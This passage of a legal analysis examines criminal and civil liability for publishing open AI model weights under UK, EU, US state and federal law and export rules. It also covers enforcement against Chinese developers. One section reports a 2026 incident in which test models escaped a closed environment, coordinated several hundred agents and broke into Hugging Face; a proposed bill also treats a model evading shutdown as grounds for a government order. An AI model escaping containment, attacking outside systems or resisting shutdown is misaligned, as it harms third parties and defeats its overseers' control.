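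The offence does not cover ransomware, so this paragraph treats each of the three releases as the release of an image model. A modifier who trains the model on abuse pictures and advertises it, as in release C, is the kind of offender the Home Office had in mind. The original developer's position is less certain, because "facilitating the creation of" is a broad phrase and someone can always adapt a general model for abuse. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but that assurance is not in the statute and does not bind a court. The developer's better argument is that "for use" refers to a model's purpose, and the purpose of a general image model is to make pictures of all kinds. That reading would also protect the company in release B, which knows how offenders use its earlier model but does not build the successor for them.

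Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, could reach further. It covers "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of a person, and carries up to three years in prison. A developer is guilty if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it made, adapted or supplied a model for that use. The developer's private intentions do not settle the matter, so a court could look at its advertising, its training data and the warnings it had received. If a developer learns that its model has become a standard nudification tool and then publishes a successor unchanged, it is more exposed to this offence than to American accomplice law.

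The developer has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. With published weights, nearly every useful step comes before release, such as removing nude pictures from the training data and testing whether a little further training restores the ability to make these images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence. Courts will have to decide whether a developer has taken all reasonable steps if any user can delete the filters it relied on.

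The EU has been working on an offence similar to section 72. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a revised directive on child sexual abuse that would require governments to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for such crimes. The Parliament then had to agree a text with the governments, and each country would have to write it into its own criminal law. In 2026 the Parliament also voted to add nudification systems to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, but companies that breach the Act face fines, not prison sentences for their staff.

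### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its most advanced models and had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (copies of the models working on their own). He testified that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

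The incident is weak evidence about what a distributor of weights should be liable for, because OpenAI had not published these models and ran them on its own systems, with no user or modifier involved. Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, and the models it hosts played no part in it.

A criminal charge would be difficult even against OpenAI. The main federal hacking law requires proof that the defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not consider a charge under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the position changes after several incidents, because a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents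 might do. That argument could be extended to companies that publish weights, but users launch those agents, and a company that knows agents sometimes attack strangers knows only of a general risk.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

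### Four proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want AI companies to be criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. Reports from 1 October 2026 differ on whether their bill had been introduced. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's bill as upcoming, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the two senators had introduced it. As Roll Call describes the plan, companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The criminal penalties for hacking would also clearly apply to AI companies, or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

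This is the proposal most likely to affect the company in release B. Publishing a stronger model without new safeguards, after police reports of attacks on hospitals, could well count as reckless design, and the company could no longer defend itself by saying it never wanted the attacks. If the bill makes recklessness grounds only for damages, however, criminal liability hardly changes. The bill would also have to specify whether a company that designs a model file is responsible for an agent someone else builds with it.

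The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would create only civil liability, but it clearly covers published weights. A developer would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings. It would also be strictly liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous at the time of "sale or distribution", even if people misused the product, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Distribution includes free distribution, and the bill has no exemption for open-source models. The bill would also void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which threatens the disclaimers in most open-source licences.

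A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Most popular open models have licences that authorise changes, and developers now expect someone to remove their models' refusals. The modifier's work in release C could therefore fail to qualify as a substantial modification, leaving the company in release A without this defence. The modifier would also have trouble escaping liability, because the bill treats anyone who designs a product as a developer and includes fine-tuning in its definition of design. A hosting site that only stores files neither designs nor operates the model, so it would probably fall outside the bill.

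Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. For an open release, the parties would dispute whether an agent that a stranger runs on a downloaded model is still the developer's agent.

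The AI Kill Switch Act would be the hardest for an open-weight developer to obey. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it in July 2026. Large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Events that would justify an order include at least ten deaths, economic damage of at least $100 million, or a model trying to evade shutdown.

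No developer can shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. If the bill's shutdown duty covers published models, a company that releases one is in breach from the first download, and penalties of up to $20 million a day could exceed $7 billion in a year. In practice, that would prohibit covered companies from publishing their best models. If the duty covers only the copies a company runs itself, it does not restrict the release of open weights. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, so many smaller open developers would be exempt either way.

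All four proposals lapse in early January 2027 unless the present Congress passes them first.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties. A licence that restricts who may use the model, or what they may use it for, may not qualify.

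The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had passed by 2024. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

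Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance. The code calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to train them away, taking account of how the company releases the model, but no safeguard on published weights reliably does so. Meta declined to sign. If the model in release B is above the threshold, the company is probably in breach of the AI Act, because it took no further precautions after the police reports. The modifier in release C is probably not in breach. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that trained the original model, and under the Commission's guidelines, a person who alters a model generally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of that power.

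The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defective model can claim damages without proving carelessness. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A graduate student who releases weights non-commercially is therefore exempt, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers for its paid services may not be. A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability. The directive lets people claim for death, injury and damaged property, but a hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

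California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. Open models get no exemption, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A gang's use of a model to attack one hospital after another would usually fall outside this definition.

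New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that would have applied directly to publishing a model. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for changes that brought it much closer to California's law, with reports due within 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Justice Department could still challenge both state laws, because President Trump told it in December 2025 to contest state AI rules that he considers obstructive.

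### Export controls

Export law could make publishing weights a serious crime in itself, because publication makes them available in almost every country at once. An American who wilfully exports something without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone misused it.

US export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain freely. A January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful models also exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it four months later. But the Commerce Department has narrowed the exemption before. Since 2020 it has controlled files that are ready to print a gun, even when they are posted online for free. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence, which showed that it will act against named models at short notice. If it sent a similar order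 to a company about to release weights and the company published anyway, a prosecutor would have a much simpler case than under any accomplice charge. The company would reply that published material is exempt and that the order was a prior restraint on speech.

### How a breach could prove fault

The fine for breaching a duty may matter less to a developer than the effect of the breach in a later lawsuit. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the statute aimed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI LEAD Act would go further and deem a product defective if it broke an applicable safety law, though a developer that obeyed the law could still be held liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly presumes a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm that occurred. Lawyers for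 an injured person will probably argue that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk are such requirements.

In Germany, the EU AI Act could supply the duty of care that a negligent homicide charge requires. French law raises the maximum sentence for involuntary homicide from three years to five when the defendant deliberately broke a specific safety duty set by statute or regulation. A French court would have to decide whether an EU regulation such as the AI Act counts. In the United States, breaching such a duty would help to show recklessness, much as skipping a promised precaution would. California's SB 53 requires large developers to make such promises.

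Causation would remain a problem, because failing to file a report rarely makes a ransomware attack succeed. But the duties weaken one of the main arguments against liability, which is that companies will stop testing if the results can be used to convict them. A developer required by law to test would break the law by stopping.

### Publishers in China

Most of these laws work best against companies that have offices, money or staff in the country enforcing them. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. China does not extradite its own citizens, so an American prosecutor can indict a Chinese executive but usually has to wait for him to travel. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, stood trial in Ohio only because he went to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. French courts can try a defendant in his absence, but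 an unenforceable sentence would do little to deter a Chinese company.

The new offences and duties have similar limits. Britain's image-generator offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and organisations, and by people who live in Britain if the act is also a crime where it took place, so it would not normally cover a publisher in China. The EU requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts open-source developers unless their model poses systemic risk. Under the AI LEAD Act, a foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States before making a product available there. If it refused, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying the product, but a court order would not remove the file from a server in China.

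Governments have more power over the companies between a model's developer and its users. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its authority over technology from foreign adversaries to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. It could try to restrict a Chinese model in the same way, which would affect hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses that use the model. The trade blacklist is less useful because it restricts what Americans sell to a listed company. Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, was added in January 2025, but the listing does not stop Americans from downloading its models.

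The AI LEAD Act would also let an injured person sue the operator of an AI product as though it were the developer, if the actual developer is beyond the court's reach. The EU's directive does something similar with importers. An American company that builds a customer-service agent on a Chinese model would therefore bear a risk that would fall on the developer if the model were American, and might choose a different model as a result. The provision would not help the victims of a ransomware gang, because the gang runs the model itself.
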